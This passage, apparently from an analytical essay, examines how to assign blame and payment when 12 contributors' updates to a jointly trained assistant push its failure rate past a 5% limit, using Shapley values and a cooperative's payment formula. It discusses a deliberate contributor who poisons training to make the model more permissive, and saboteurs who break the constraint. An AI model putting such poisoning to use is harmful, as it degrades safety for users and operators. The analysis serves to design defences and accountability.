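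Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, offer a way to divide it. Imagine the contributors joining one by one in a random order, and assign the breach to whoever joins when the rate first passes 5%. A contributor's Shapley value is the share of all possible orders in which that happens. The general formula for contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

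where the sum runs over every group S that excludes i, |S| is the number of members in S, n is the total number of contributors, and v is 1 if a group breaks the limit and 0 if it doesn't. Six contributors bring the rate to exactly 5%, so the seventh always causes the breach. Each contributor is seventh in one order out of 12, so each gets a share of 1/12.

*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) argues that a group can be to blame for an outcome that its members could have avoided by coordinating. Here, any six contributors could have prevented the breach by holding back their updates, though none could have done so alone. The paper first assigns blame to groups, taking into account beliefs about the likely effects of their actions, and then divides it among the members using Shapley values.

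The result depends on who counts as a party. The server's operator might have been able to test the merged model and refuse it. If the operator is then counted as a thirteenth party, without whose approval the breach could not have happened, its Shapley value is 6/13, or 46%, and each contributor's falls to about 4.5%. That seems reasonable if all 12 contributors followed the agreed rules, because the operator's screening allowed their updates to add up.

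Shapley values are also hard to compute for a real run. Twelve contributors form 4,096 possible groups and 25 form more than 33 million. An exact answer would require retraining the model for each group, since every update affects the ones that follow.

### If one contributor acted deliberately

If one of the 12 contributors meant to break the limit, their Shapley value is still 1/12, because the calculation uses only the effects of their update. The size of the update does affect the value. If the deliberate contributor added 2 points and the other 11 added 0.5 each, the larger update would cause the breach in a third of all orders, and each of the others would cause it in about 6%.

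Intent matters for blame. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes a framework with nine factors, including causation, knowledge, foreseeability, capability and intent. A contributor that knew the other updates would use up the headroom, and added its own in order to pass the limit, is more to blame than one that had no way of knowing. The paper also notes the objection that Shapley values can put more blame on those who contributed more to the shared task.

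The parties might therefore use Shapley values to divide the cost of the repair and decide separately whether to exclude or penalise the deliberate contributor. Proving intent would usually take evidence beyond the updates, such as messages or falsified data, because an honest contributor with different values could send the same updates. Excluding the deliberate contributor wouldn't repair the model, and in the original case the model's failure rate would still be 7.5%.

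### Paying for updates that break the constraint

The cooperative proposed by Yoon and colleagues pays members for each update that passes their filters and improves the model. In round t, member i's credit is the improvement in a shared validation loss if the cooperative applied only that member's filtered gradient g̃ᵢ:

cᵢᵗ = L_val(θᵗ) − L_val(θᵗ − η g̃ᵢ)

The cooperative adds up these credits over an accounting period, with an optional weight ωₜ for each round, to get a total Gᵢ = Σₜ ωₜcᵢᵗ. It then divides the period's revenue R:

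payment to i = R · Gᵢ^α / Σⱼ Gⱼ^α

With α = 1, payment is proportional to the total credit. A higher α gives the largest contributors a bigger share.

Suppose each of the 12 updates passes its owner's filter and lowers the validation loss by 0.01. If the period's revenue is $120,000, each member receives $10,000, even though the merged model has a failure rate of 8%. The shares always add up to 1, so the rule pays out all the revenue whether or not the model meets its constraint. The weights ωₜ can shift payment toward later rounds but can't reduce the total.

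The rule can also reward the deliberate contributor. If its update makes the assistant more permissive and lowers the validation loss by 0.02, it receives 2/13 of the revenue with α = 1 and 4/15 with α = 2. This could happen in practice, because malicious contributors raised the model's conversation score in the joint training that Tao and colleagues studied. The formula also needs a correction for negative totals. Yoon and colleagues intend to reward only improvements, but α = 2 squares a negative total, so a member whose updates made the model worse would be paid for the damage.

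### Making payment depend on a later test

The cooperative could hold the revenue until a later checkpoint and pay it only if the merged model meets the constraint. This amendment and the charge described below go beyond what Yoon and colleagues propose, and both are untested.

In the case with 12 contributors, the cooperative would withhold the whole $120,000 and could spend some of it on repairs. It shouldn't give the withheld money to whoever runs the test, because the tester would then profit from failing the model. The delay in payment would be hardest on small members that have to pay for computing in the meantime. Members would also bear the risk that a noisy test fails an acceptable model.

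Conditional payment has the same weakness as the leave-one-out test. If 11 members are going to send their updates anyway, the twelfth can't save the payment by withholding its own, because the failure rate will still be 7.5%. A member has a financial reason to withhold its update only if that update would decide whether the model passes, and it can know that only if the server publishes the current failure rate. A saboteur could also push the model over the limit to deny everyone their pay.

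Charging members for each update's estimated effect on the constraint would give every member a reason to avoid harm. At $1,000 per 0.1 points, each of the 12 members would lose $5,000 of its $10,000 payment for a 0.5-point effect. But a 1,000-prompt test is too noisy to measure an effect that small, so each test would need many more prompts. Separate tests would also miss harm that arises only when updates combine, so the cooperative would still need to base part of the payment on a test of the merged model.
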